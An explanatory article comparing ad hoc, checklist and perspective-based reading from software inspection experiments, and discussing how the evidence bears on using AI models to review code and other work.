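# Perspectives, checklists or open-ended review: designing AI reviewers of AI output with evidence from software inspection experiments

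## What are the three ways of reviewing, and how is a reviewer scored?

Software inspection is the practice of having people read a program, or a document that describes one, to find faults before anyone relies on it. Since the 1990s researchers have run controlled experiments on whether to let readers work in their own way, give them a checklist, or give each of them a different job to do with the text. Anyone who uses one AI model to review another's work now faces the same choice.

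Here, a defect is a fault that would make the work wrong or unfit for its purpose. This short Python function has three defects.

```python
def mean_response_time(times, limit):
    """Mean of the response times, leaving out any
    above the limit. Returns None if none are left."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(times)):
        if times[i] <= limit:
            total += times[i]
    return total / len(times)
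```

Python numbers list items from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first response time. The last line divides by the number of all response times, when it should divide by the number the function kept. The function also never returns None. It returns zero if all the response times are above the limit, and it crashes on an empty list.

An open-ended reviewer gets only the instruction "find the defects in this function." The inspection literature calls this ad hoc reading, and *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) describes it as driven largely by the inspector's own interests and experience. A careful programmer would probably see all three faults within a minute or two, but a hurried one might stop after spotting the loop fault.

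Checklist-based reading gives every reviewer the same list of questions or defect types. Some of the oldest printed questions still apply. In the 1976 IBM paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan asks whether all increment counts start correctly at 0 or 1, whether a test checks the correct condition, and whether it uses the correct variable. The first question directs the reviewer to the loop. The other two concern the comparison with the limit, which is correct. None of them covers the divisor, so a reviewer who checks only these questions could miss it.

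Scenario-based reading replaces the list with a step-by-step procedure, aimed at one class of defect or one use of the document. In perspective-based reading, which is a kind of scenario-based reading, each reviewer takes the part of one user of the document and builds something that user would need. Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, wrote such procedures for requirements documents, which state what a system must do. Their tester makes up a test or set of tests for each requirement and meanwhile answers five questions:

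- Is there enough information to identify the item under test and the criteria for testing it?
- Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
- Will the test yield the correct value in the correct units?
- Could the implementor read the requirement another way?
- Does the requirement make sense, given what the reader knows about the application?

In the procedure adapted to the function above, the reviewer writes down a test case with times of 100, 200 and 900 and a limit of 500. The answer should be 150. Following the code by hand gives 66.7, and working out why exposes both the skipped item and the wrong divisor. A second case, with every time above the limit, should give None but gives 0. The question about units exposes a possible fourth defect. The description names no unit for the times or the limit, so a caller could pass milliseconds for one and seconds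 for the other. Whether this counts as a defect depends on who keeps the list of defects, which matters a good deal when someone counts them.

### From the inspection meeting to the individual reader

Michael Fagan began in hardware engineering. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that an error in silicon meant scrapping the pieces, fixing the design and manufacturing them again. He therefore formed teams of engineers to inspect designs even after exhaustive testing, and they found many defects that the tests had missed. In 1971 he moved to software, where nobody seemed to measure how much effort went into fixing mistakes, and tried inspecting programs in the same way. He and his team then spent three and a half years varying the number of inspectors and their roles, measuring the results and interviewing the people involved.

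The process Fagan published in 1976 has five steps. The team gets an overview of the work, and then each member studies the documents alone. At the inspection meeting, a "reader", usually the programmer who will write or has written the code, paraphrases the work aloud while the team looks for errors. The reader covers every piece of logic and takes every branch at least once. The author then fixes the errors, and a moderator checks the fixes. Fagan considers four people a good team: the moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. They meet for no more than two hours at a time, because they find fewer errors after that. They don't discuss solutions in the meeting, and Fagan reports that adding even one more objective made inspections markedly worse at finding defects.

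Fagan expected reviewers to find most defects in the meeting. They prepared in order to understand the design, and although they sometimes noticed flagrant errors while preparing, they noticed far more together. Later researchers doubted this. *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta's 1997 summary of their experiments, describes 88 inspections observed over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, on a project of about 75,000 lines of code. They randomly assigned the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of teams (one or two), and whether two teams inspected the code independently or one after the other with repairs in between. Two reviewers did better than one, but four did no better than two. The structure of the process explained 3% of the variation in how many defects an inspection found, while the size and function of the code, together with who reviewed it, explained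 50%.

In another of their experiments, reviewers who never met found more defects than teams that did. If neither the meeting nor the arrangement of teams matters much, the obvious thing to examine next is what each person does while reading alone. The 50% doesn't by itself show that better reading instructions would help, because it combines easy and hard code, and good and bad reviewers. Testing that required experiments that varied the instructions.

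### Why models have joined the reviewers

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text so that it can answer questions, write code and comment on code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and takes the next step without waiting for a person. A model reviewer is a language model asked to find defects in code, a design or a proof.

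Agents produce code faster than people can read it. At Meta, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. The amount of code in each change that a human merged roughly doubled over the same year, and the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

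Companies mostly combine model reviewers with other safeguards. Anthropic's team for Claude Code, its coding agent, uses layers of automated checks, model reviews and, depending on the risk, human approval, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Meta's model reviewer sorts every part of a change into predefined safe signals, such as removing dead code, and risk signals, such as a logic error or a security hole. It accepts a change automatically only if every part matches a safe signal and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. This is close to checklist-based reading. Adams and colleagues found that changes that had gone through the whole automated system were later reverted by engineers a third as often as other changes. But the system already selects low-risk changes, so this is weak evidence about how many defects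 the model reviewer can find.

Adding a model reviewer may not relieve human reviewers either. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Perhaps the most overloaded developers are the ones who turn to AI review, which could hide a benefit. Still, a reviewer isn't necessarily better than none, and scoring reviewers is the way to find out whether they help.

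### Scoring a review

Suppose a program contains 20 known defects, and a reviewer hands in 15 reports. Nine of them each identify a different known defect. The other 6 are false reports, which means they flag something that isn't a defect.

Recall is the share of the known defects that the review reports, here 9/20, or 45%. Precision is the share of the reports that are correct, here 9/15, or 60%. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

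F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.45 / 1.05 ≈ 0.51

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging every line, which would give perfect recall but very low precision. F1 treats recall and precision as equally important, but in reviewing they often aren't. F2, in the last column, is a version of F1 that treats recall as twice as important as precision. A second reviewer, B, submits 60 reports on the same program, and 15 of them are correct.

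| Reviewer | Reports | Correct | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 9 | 45% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The first reviewer scores higher on F1, but the second scores higher on F2. Which ranking is right depends on how much a missed defect matters compared with the time someone spends dismissing 45 false reports. Broccia and colleagues, who scored their human inspectors by F1, concede in a footnote that a weighted score would have suited the task better. The same caution applies to a single F1 score for a model reviewer, and separate recall and precision figures are much more useful.

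Recall is also hard to measure because it requires knowing the total number of defects. Fagan used the measure in 1976 under the name "error detection efficiency", reporting 82% for a program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections there found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing before acceptance found another 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The total of 46 therefore includes only the errors found by then, and any undiscovered errors would make the true figure lower than 82%.

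Experimenters get around this problem by putting defects into the work on purpose, which is called seeding. Basili and colleagues used a 17-page specification for a bank teller machine with 29 seeded defects, and had two people grade each review without knowing which technique the reader had used. Seeding gives a known total for calculating the share of defects found, but it makes precision harder to judge, because a real fault that nobody planted, like the missing units in the function above, counts as a false report unless the graders revise their list.

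### Alone or together

All of these scores can describe one reviewer or several. Individual recall is the recall of a single review. Pooled recall is the recall of several independent reviews combined, counting a defect as found if any of them reports it. A nominal team is a group of reviewers who work separately and whose findings are pooled without a meeting.

A technique can have higher individual recall than another but lower pooled recall. Suppose three open-ended reviewers each find 9 of the 20 defects, but their findings overlap so much that together they find only 11. Three reviewers with different assignments find 8 each, but with less overlap, so together they find 15. The open-ended reviewers have higher individual recall (45% against 40%) but lower pooled recall (55% against 75%). Pooling also accumulates false reports, so the pool with more defects may also be more tedious to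 check.

This possibility is built into perspective-based reading. Each reader looks at the document from one narrow angle that isn't supposed to cover all of it, so the benefit should show up mainly in the team. In the pilot run of the experiment by Basili and colleagues, on documents from NASA's own field, individuals did very slightly better with their usual technique (13.6% against 13.4%), while simulated teams of three did slightly better with perspectives (31.3% against 30.1%). The higher-scoring technique therefore depended on whether individuals or teams were measured, but neither gap was statistically significant, so the results don't favor either technique.

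The experiments try to determine which instructions help reviewers find more defects when the reviewer, the work and the effort are held equal. The Lucent results suggest that a difference between reviewers or between programs could easily be mistaken for a difference between techniques. Effort means hours for people, and the number of runs and the amount of text read and written for models. It has to be equal because three perspective reviews will usually find more defects than one open-ended review, but so might three open-ended reviews, so isolating the effect of the instructions requires comparing three reviews with three.

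The instructions also have to match their label. In inspection, a perspective consists of a procedure and a product. The tester writes test cases, the designer drafts a high-level design, the user writes a manual, and each answers questions along the way. A persona in a prompt is often only a job title, as in "You are a senior test engineer. Find the defects in this code." Fagan's roles were closer to this, since he asked team members to take the viewpoint of designer, coder or tester without giving each role its own way of reading. But his tester was a programmer responsible for testing the product being inspected, and brought that knowledge to the meeting. A job title in a prompt supplies no such knowledge. It might still change what a model attends to, but this would need to be tested.

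The product also shows whether the reviewer followed the procedure. Some experienced developers in the NASA study went back to their usual methods, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." A reviewer who was supposed to write tests but has none to show probably did the same. A job title alone provides no such evidence, and an experiment that finds no benefit from telling a model that it is a tester hasn't yet tried perspective-based reading.

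## What did the first controlled experiments on inspectors find?

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared open-ended reading, a checklist and scenarios in an experiment with 48 graduate students. Teams using scenarios found about half of the known defects, while the other teams found about a third. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Their later paper, which has the same main title, lists every team's score for both the students and the professionals, so readers can check how far the result depends on a few good teams or on the order in which people worked.

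### A list of defect types, a checklist and three scenarios

The students were taking a course in formal methods and worked in teams of three. After practising on a specification for a bank of elevators, each team inspected two requirements documents, a 24-page one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. Most of the text was in SCR, a formal notation that sets out a system's events and outputs in tables. The researchers inspected the documents themselves and found 42 defects in the water-level one and 26 in the cruise-control one, none of them deliberately planted. They used those totals to calculate recall.

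Each student had two hours to read alone and write down every suspected defect with its page and line. The team then met for up to two hours and compiled a single list, and the team's recall is the share of known defects on that list. (The meetings added nothing on balance, so pooling the separate lists would have given similar scores.)

Every reader received the same taxonomy of eight defect types. Four are omissions, such as a missing function or interface, and four are errors in what the document contains, such as ambiguity or contradiction. The ad hoc readers got nothing else. Checklist readers also got about thirty questions, which the researchers picked from several industrial checklists and sorted under the same types. Some questions are fairly specific, but others are as broad as "Are the requirements clear and unambiguous?"

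In a scenario team, each member got a different procedure. The researchers wrote these procedures by taking items from the checklist and replacing them with instructions for answering them. The scenario for data type inconsistencies goes roughly like this:

1. List every data object that the overview mentions, such as a hardware component or a variable. Check that each one appears in the section on external interfaces.
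2. For each object in that section, write down its name, class, data type, acceptable values, failure value, units or rate, and initial value. Compare the entry with the overview, check the units of any physical quantity, and work out whether a computed value could ever fall outside the acceptable range.
3. Go through the functional requirements and find every reference to a data object. Check that the requirement lists the object as an input or output, and that it doesn't use the object in a way that conflicts with the entries from step 2.

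The reader produces a table of data objects. Suppose an overview specifies an alarm that sounds when the water falls below 14 centimetres, while the interface section lists a sensor that reads in inches and no value for a broken sensor. A reader who fills in the row for the water level will notice that the units conflict and that the value for a broken sensor is missing. The checklist also includes a question about whether the document specifies the units and ranges of all inputs, but a reader can answer "yes" after glancing at a few of them.

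The remaining two scenarios require similar work. For incorrect functionality, the reader writes an invariant for each mode of the system, a condition that determines when the system must stay in that mode or leave it. The reader then looks for a sequence of events that puts the system in the mode without satisfying the condition, or leaves it stuck there. For missing or ambiguous functionality, the reader lists the events that each requirement monitors and looks for a sequence that would produce two different outputs or none.

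### Recall with each technique

The table gives average team recall, with the number of inspections in brackets.

| Document | Technique | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | Ad hoc | 43% (6) | 24% (2) |
| Water level | Checklist | 41% (4) | 17% (2) |
| Water level | Scenarios | 57% (6) | 43% (2) |
| Cruise control | Ad hoc | 31% (7) | 27% (2) |
| Cruise control | Checklist | 24% (4) | 15% (2) |
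| Cruise control | Scenarios | 45% (5) | 33% (2) |
| Both | Ad hoc | 37% (13) | 25% (4) |
| Both | Checklist | 33% (8) | 16% (4) |
| Both | Scenarios | 51% (11) | 38% (4) |

Scenarios raised recall from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals, compared with ad hoc and checklist teams combined. The gains were similar in percentage points (16 and 17), but the professionals started lower, so their relative gain was larger, at about 80% against 46%. Basili and colleagues put the students' improvement at about 35%, which is lower than the 46% calculated from these averages. Among the students' inspections, the choice of technique accounted for 36% of the variation and the choice of document for 29%.

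Among students, the difference between checklist and ad hoc reading was well within chance, and among professionals the ad hoc readers did significantly better. Porter and Votta think this is because a checklist's questions are too general and come with no strategy for answering them. That seems right but incomplete, because their ad hoc readers had the taxonomy, with a definition of each type, which is already a short checklist. The experiment therefore tested whether thirty questions help someone who already has the eight headings, and they didn't. A reader with no list at all might have done worse than either kind of reader.

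The researchers compiled the checklist themselves and expected it to do worse than the scenarios. They took its questions from industry, so it was a reasonable sample of what companies were using, but nobody had tuned it to these documents. The scenarios closely fit the SCR notation, with its modes, monitored events and data objects. Some of their advantage could come from that fit rather than from having a procedure.

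*Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reports that scenario readers in the student experiment did significantly better than other readers on the defects their scenarios targeted, and about as well on the rest. The team scores partly support this. The researchers later applied the scenarios themselves and estimated that more than half of the known defects lay outside all three. The best student team still reported 74% of the defects in the water-level document, so it must have found many that no scenario targeted. Perhaps filling in a table makes people read closely enough to notice other defects. However, "about as well" only means that the difference wasn't significant, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a small loss on the untargeted defects.

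Separate assignments also didn't keep readers from finding the same defects. In one scenario team, the three members individually found 9, 6 and 18 of the 42 water-level defects, a total of 33 findings, but the team's final list had only 23 defects.

### Could practice, good teams or the defect list explain the gap?

The researchers used a partial (or fractional) factorial design, which leaves out some combinations. Each team did two inspections, and a team that began with scenarios had to use them again in the second. The researchers ruled out having every team use every technique in a balanced order because someone who has learned a scenario might keep using it, perhaps without noticing, in a later ad hoc inspection.

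As a result, 8 of the 11 student inspections with scenarios took place in the second round, while 10 of the 13 ad hoc inspections took place in the first. Practice could have made scenarios look better than they are, but it can't account for much of the 16-point gap, because the published analysis of variance implies that the students' average recall differed by only about 3 points between the rounds.

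Chance differences between teams are harder to rule out. Three student teams and one professional team used scenarios twice, and Porter and Votta concede that they can't tell whether these teams were better to begin with. This matters most for the professionals, because there were only 18 of them, in six teams. (A University of Maryland summary of the project counts 21 professionals.) Their four scenario inspections came from three teams, and the statistical test assumes that a team's two inspections are independent.

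Still, the professional scenario teams did at least as well as every other team on both documents. On the water-level document they scored 31% and 55%, while the other four teams scored between 17% and 29%. On the cruise-control document they scored 27% and 38%, against 12% to 27% for the others. That pattern is fairly unlikely to appear twice by chance, although the size of the professionals' gain is very uncertain.

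The professionals scored lower than the students in every row of the table, probably more because the notation was less familiar to them than because they were worse inspectors. The students were taking a whole course on formal methods, whereas the professionals had two 75-minute lectures on inspection and SCR. More than half of the students had also worked in industry for at least two years, so the two groups differed less than their labels suggest. Porter and Votta conclude that students can be an adequate model of professionals in such experiments. That looks fair for ranking scenarios above the other techniques, but an experiment with students would have given a poor estimate of how many defects the professionals find.

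The list of known defects is another weakness. The same researchers combined two existing schemes into a taxonomy, turned it into a checklist, turned parts of the checklist into scenarios, and compiled the list used to score everyone's reports. They may well have searched the documents with their own categories in mind, in which case the list would contain more of the defects that scenarios are good at finding. The number of listed defects that fall outside the scenarios limits how large this bias could be, but only a list compiled by someone else would rule it out.

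### Perspectives at NASA

Basili and a different group of colleagues then tested perspective-based reading on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve developers took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others in June 1995.

The tester writes tests, the designer writes a high-level design, and the user writes a manual. When Regnell and colleagues partly repeated the experiment with the Maryland group's materials, they gave each role a specific modelling technique. Testers used equivalence partitioning, sorting the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and testing one from each. Designers used structured analysis, which describes a system as processes with data flowing between them. Users wrote use cases, which describe how someone gets the system to do a particular thing.

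A requirement from the bank teller document shows how the three readings come apart. The bank computer has to check whether a bank code is valid, and a code is valid if the bank issued the cash card. The input is a request to verify the card, with a serial number and a password. The output is a valid or invalid bank code. Working through it might go like this:

- **The tester** sorts cards into those that this bank issued and those that it didn't, picks one of each, and writes down the input and the expected output. This exposes a gap at once, because the input contains no bank code to check.
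- **The designer** draws the check as a process and traces the data flowing into it. It needs some record of the cards that the bank has issued, so the designer searches the document for the part of the system that keeps this record.
- **The user** writes the manual's instructions for a customer whose card fails the check. To do that, the user needs to know what the machine displays and whether it returns the card.

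Other requirements might answer some of these questions. The reader then has to find those requirements and check that they agree, which is also a way to find defects.

On Monday, each developer read two documents with their usual technique. On Wednesday, they learned one of the perspectives and used it on two more. Two of the documents were generic. One described the bank teller machine, and the other described a parking garage and had 27 seeded defects in 16 pages. The other two were NASA specifications for flight dynamics software, with 15 seeded defects each. Half the developers read the bank teller document on Monday and the garage document on Wednesday, and the other half did the reverse. The NASA documents alternated in the same way, so nobody read the same document twice.

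The usual technique also had some structure, having developed at Goddard over the years around certain types of concern to raise with a document's authors. The experiment therefore compared a new procedure with the habits of people already trained to review requirements.

Twelve people would have made only four real teams, so the researchers simulated teams, known as nominal teams. They formed every possible trio with one tester, one designer and one user, pooled what the three had found, and averaged the teams' scores, known as pooled recall. They did the same with every possible trio of people using the usual technique.

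| Run and documents | Individuals, usual | Individuals, perspective | p | Teams, usual | Teams, perspective | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 20.6% | 24.9% | 0.21 | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 0.96 | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| 1995, generic | 24.6% | 32.1% | 0.002 | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 0.48 | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

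The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to perspectives (or, for individuals, a gap at least this large in either direction) if only chance were at work. For teams, the researchers calculated it by comparing the real split of developers with the other possible splits. The 14 developers in the 1995 run could be split into the two groups in 3,003 ways, and only one of these gave perspectives a bigger advantage on the generic documents than the real split did. The real split therefore ranks second, which gives a p-value of 2/3,003, or about 0.0007.

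Perspectives did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and significantly better in three. The individual gain on generic documents surprised the researchers, who had expected only teams to benefit. It also explains most of the team gain on those documents. If three readers each find 24.6% of the defects independently, together they find 1 − 0.754³, or 57%. At 32.1% each, they find 69%. Better individual reading would therefore account for about 12 of the 14 points the simulated teams gained, even if the readers' findings overlapped as much as before. This estimate is rough because it treats all defects as equally easy to find. On the NASA documents, the same calculation accounts for about 3 of the 6 points gained. The results suggest that a large part of the benefit came from having a procedure at all, and less from giving people different ones.

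The perspectives overlapped considerably. In 1995 the designers found 11 defects in the bank teller document. Testers or users also found nine of these, and both groups found five of the nine. The overlap was greater on the NASA documents.

Working conditions made far more difference than the technique. After the pilot, the researchers shortened the NASA documents, added a practice session for them, and moved everyone from their own desks, where the phone rang, to a classroom. Recall on the NASA documents with the usual technique rose from 14% to 47%. Different people took part, so not all of this is due to the conditions, but no reading technique in either experiment produced a gain close to 33 points.

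### Monday against Wednesday

The developers did all their reading with a perspective on the second day, after spending the first looking for seeded defects in requirements documents. The results therefore count anything they learned on the first day as an effect of the technique. The small p-values show that the second day's reading beat the first's by more than chance would explain, but they would be just as small if practice were the whole reason. Basili and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate practice from technique. They left out a control group because each participant cost more than $1,000 and because volunteers in such a group would have learned nothing new.

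The time of day matters too. On Monday the developers read a NASA document first and a generic one second, and on Wednesday they reversed the order. If people read worse when they're tired, this favours perspectives on the generic documents and works against them on the NASA ones. The individual gains in the table for 1995 fit that pattern, at 7.5 points on generic documents and 4.0 on NASA documents. If reading a document first raises scores equally for both kinds, averaging the two gains cancels the effect and leaves a gain of 5.8 points from Monday to Wednesday in 1995, and 2.1 in the pilot.

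A 2015 post on the blog *The Shape of Code* reanalyzed the original data from Basili and colleagues using a mixed-model regression, which accounts for the same person appearing several times in the data. The kind of document and whether people read it first or second that day predicted how many defects they found. Perspective-based reading made no noticeable difference to how many they found, although it was one of several factors that predicted the number of false reports.

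This seriously challenges the original conclusion, but the schedule limits it. The technique and the kind of document together determine whether the document was read first or second, so no regression can distinguish "people read the first document better" from "perspectives help more on generic documents".

The experiment may also have understated the benefit, because some experienced developers fell back on their usual methods on Wednesday, especially with the familiar NASA documents. Less experienced developers seemed to follow the procedure more closely, and one said, "It really helps to have a perspective because it focuses my questions." Years of work as a tester, designer or user had little to do with how well someone did in that role. Partly ignoring the perspectives would have lowered Wednesday's scores, while whatever everyone had learned on Monday would have raised them. Basili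 and colleagues suggested running the experiment again with a group that gets no training on the second day.

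## Did the advantage of scenarios and perspectives survive replication?

The advantage survived replication only in part. Some later experiments found gains about as large as those in the first experiments, but people who had worked on the original perspective study ran the most favourable of them. The other experiments mostly found a small gain, no gain, or an advantage for the checklist.

The first replications tested the scenarios that Porter, Votta and Basili wrote for requirements documents. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the experiment using materials from the original researchers. Miller, Wood and Roper published another replication in 1998, as did Sandahl and colleagues. Cheng and Jeffery had tried a different kind of scenario in 1996, in which each reader checks one type of element, such as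 the system's inputs, files or outputs.

Most of the experiments compared perspectives with a checklist. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) tested both on code with developers at Bosch Telecom. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) used design diagrams in UML, a standard notation for showing how the parts of a program fit together. In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading* (Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues), students at Osaka University also read UML diagrams. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) covers two runs of a version of the NASA experiment in Brazil.

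In the table, the first four years are years of publication and the rest are the years in which people did the reading.

| Experiment | Year | Readers | Work inspected | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Jeffery | 1996 | Students | Requirements | Scenarios against ad hoc | Ad hoc readers found more |
| Fusaro and colleagues | 1997 | Students | Requirements | Scenarios against ad hoc and checklist | No advantage for scenarios |
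| Miller and colleagues | 1998 | Students | Requirements | Scenarios against ad hoc or checklist | Scenario readers found more |
| Sandahl and colleagues | 1998 | Students | Requirements | Scenarios against ad hoc or checklist | No advantage for scenarios |
| Laitenberger and colleagues, code | 1998 | 60 developers | C code | Perspectives against checklist | Perspective teams ahead in all three runs |
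| Laitenberger and colleagues, design | 1999 | 18 practitioners | UML diagrams | Perspectives against checklist | Teams 58% against 43% |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 2000, 2001 | 36 students | Requirements | Perspectives against checklist | Individuals 13.8% against 11.7%, not significant |
| Sabaliauskaite and colleagues | 2001 | 59 students | UML diagrams | Perspectives against checklist | Individuals 69% against 70%, checklist teams ahead |

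### Scenarios with new readers

Fusaro and colleagues found no evidence that scenarios helped, though they confirmed that meetings don't raise the number of defects found. The Bosch paper by Laitenberger and colleagues reviews the other scenario experiments, in which Miller's students found more defects with scenarios but Sandahl's didn't. The two teams that found no advantage pointed out that their students knew little about the application and "had to learn too many new things" at once.

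This excuse is fairly plausible, given the original students' course on formal methods. But it also limits the original finding, because a technique that needs that much preparation is less useful than one that works for whoever is available.

Hayes's 1999 meta-analysis pooled the results of the two original scenario experiments and these three replications. The pooled effect favoured scenarios and was statistically significant, but its size was very uncertain. The people who invented the scenarios ran two of the five experiments, and only Miller's of the other three agreed with their results.

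In Cheng and Jeffery's experiment, readers given a scenario did worse than those given no instructions. They attributed the result to differences in experience between the groups, so it is weak evidence, but it is a useful warning that a procedure can direct people's attention to the wrong places.

### Perspectives on code at Bosch

The Bosch experiment avoids the problem with practice that weakened the one at NASA. At Bosch half of the developers began with a perspective and half with the checklist, and they swapped the next day. Laitenberger and colleagues did this three times, with 20 different developers each time. (They call it a quasi-experiment because people joined a group according to when they were free, and not at random.)

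Each developer inspected two modules of C code from Bosch's own systems, between 375 and 915 lines long, along with a specification that the researchers treated as free of defects. An experienced developer seeded the modules with defects typical of those that testing finds, and the researchers ended up counting between 8 and 16 in each. The checklist had 27 questions, such as whether array indices stay within their bounds. The two perspectives were a code analyst and a tester:

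- **The code analyst** draws a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which. Starting with the functions that call no others, the analyst works out what each group of assignments does, then combines them through the conditions and loops until there is a written description of the whole function. The analyst then compares this description with the specification.
- **The tester** draws the same graph, invents test cases that reach every branch and loop, follows the code by hand for each case, and compares the result with the specification.

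For the function that averages response times, the analyst would write something like "adds up the times within the limit, from the second one on, and divides by the number of all the times". Anyone who writes this description and compares it with the specification will notice two of the three defects.

A perspective team had one analyst and one tester, and a checklist team had two checklist readers. The scores are pooled recall.

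| Run | Teams | Gain in recall | Effect on recall | Minutes of reading per person, checklist | Minutes of reading per person, perspective | Minutes saved per defect | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 points | 1.46 | 115 | 146 | 18 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 points | 0.81 | 119 | 133 | 24 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 points | 0.97 | 168 | 151 | 7 | 0.54 |

An effect is the difference between the two techniques divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the teams' scores vary. The average effect on recall is 1.08, which most researchers would call very large. However, Laitenberger and colleagues scale their effects up because the same teams used both techniques. Without this adjustment, the three effects are 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06, and average 0.76. Multiplying the unadjusted effects by the standard deviations in the paper gives the gains in points shown above,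 and the same calculation gives the minutes saved. A gain of about 12 points is worthwhile, but it sounds less dramatic than an effect of 1.08 because it amounts to slightly more than one extra defect per module of this size.

The recall gain was significant in the first and third runs (p = 0.007 and 0.02) and borderline in the second (p = 0.10). Together, the three results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

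Perspective readers spent 26% more time reading in the first run, which might partly explain why they found more defects. But in the third run they spent 10% less time and still gained 15 points. The time spent per defect, including meetings, was also lower with perspectives in every run, with an average effect of 0.84.

### Two experiments on design diagrams

The 18 practitioners who read UML diagrams were taking a course on object-oriented development. They formed six teams of three, and each perspective team had a designer, a tester and an implementer. Including meetings, perspective teams spent 56 minutes per defect and checklist teams spent 132. Reading alone took 43 and 85 minutes per defect, which implies that the checklist readers spent roughly 50% longer and found fewer defects.

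Six teams is very few. Each team used both techniques, and either technique could have scored higher in each team, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The permutation test's p-value of 0.031 corresponds to 2 of those 64. Laitenberger and colleagues also excluded two people whose scores were very different from everyone else's, but the conclusions were the same with those scores included.

In Osaka the result was the opposite, probably because the two groups of students received different sets of diagrams. The 21 checklist readers received all of them, while the 38 perspective readers received only those relevant to their role as user, designer or implementer.

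This makes the tie between individuals, 69% against 70%, misleading. Perspective readers spent 51 minutes on average and needed about 10 minutes per defect, so they found about five defects each. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes and needed about 6 minutes per defect, so they found about ten. Ten of the 15 seeded defects is 67%, close to the paper's 70%, but five is only 33%. The perspective readers' 69% is therefore almost certainly a share of the defects in the diagrams they received.

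The perspective teams started at a disadvantage because seven of the 15 defects were in activity and component diagrams, which only one member of each team read. All three members of a checklist team read everything. Suppose each reader independently finds 70% of the defects in the material they read. A checklist team would then find about 97% of all the defects. A perspective team would find at most 97% of the other eight and 70% of the seven in those diagrams, or about 85% overall.

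Sabaliauskaite and colleagues compared some 66 billion ways of sorting the students into groups of teams, and the checklist did better in about 98% of them. But regrouping the same 59 people adds no new information about whether the technique works. The experiment does suggest that splitting the material among reviewers makes the review less effective. Splitting the material is a different decision from giving reviewers different questions about the same material.

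Laitenberger and colleagues work out in an appendix when a pair of specialists should beat a pair of generalists. Suppose a checklist reader finds any defect with probability p. A perspective reader finds the defects that the perspective targets with a higher probability h and the rest with a lower probability l, and every defect belongs to one of the two perspectives. Then

recall of a checklist pair = 1 − (1 − p)²

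recall of a perspective pair = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − l)

With p = 0.5, the checklist pair finds 75% of the defects. Perspective readers with h = 0.8 and l = 0.12 find 82% as a pair, even though each alone finds only 46% of an evenly divided set of defects. If h is only 0.6 and l is 0.1, the pair finds 64%, fewer than the checklist pair. So perspective readers do better as a pair only if they find enough additional defects within their own perspectives to make up for those they miss outside them. In Osaka, l was zero for the seven defects that only one reader could see.

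### The NASA documents in Brazil

Fabbri and colleagues used the two generic requirements documents from the NASA experiment, the bank teller machine and the parking garage, and replaced the developers' usual technique with a checklist. They ran the experiment with 18 undergraduates in December 2000 and with another 18 in May 2001.

Perspective readers did slightly better both times (13.3% against 11.4%, and 14.3% against 12.1%), but neither difference was significant, nor was the combined difference (p = 0.14). The team results were not significant either (p = 0.33 and 0.14). As at NASA, everybody used the checklist first and a perspective second, so practice should again have helped the perspective results. The only sign of a benefit was that perspective readers found defects faster, at about 3.9 an hour across both runs against about 3.0 for checklist readers, which was just significant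 (p = 0.04).

The document mattered more than the technique, with students finding 15% of the defects in the garage document and 10% of those in the bank teller document. In the first run, the nine checklist readers together found 20 of the 32 defects in the garage document, and the nine perspective readers together found 14. In the second run, the checklist readers found 14 and the perspective readers found 20. This reversal shows how much chance was involved, since either run alone could have led to a confident conclusion that the other contradicted.

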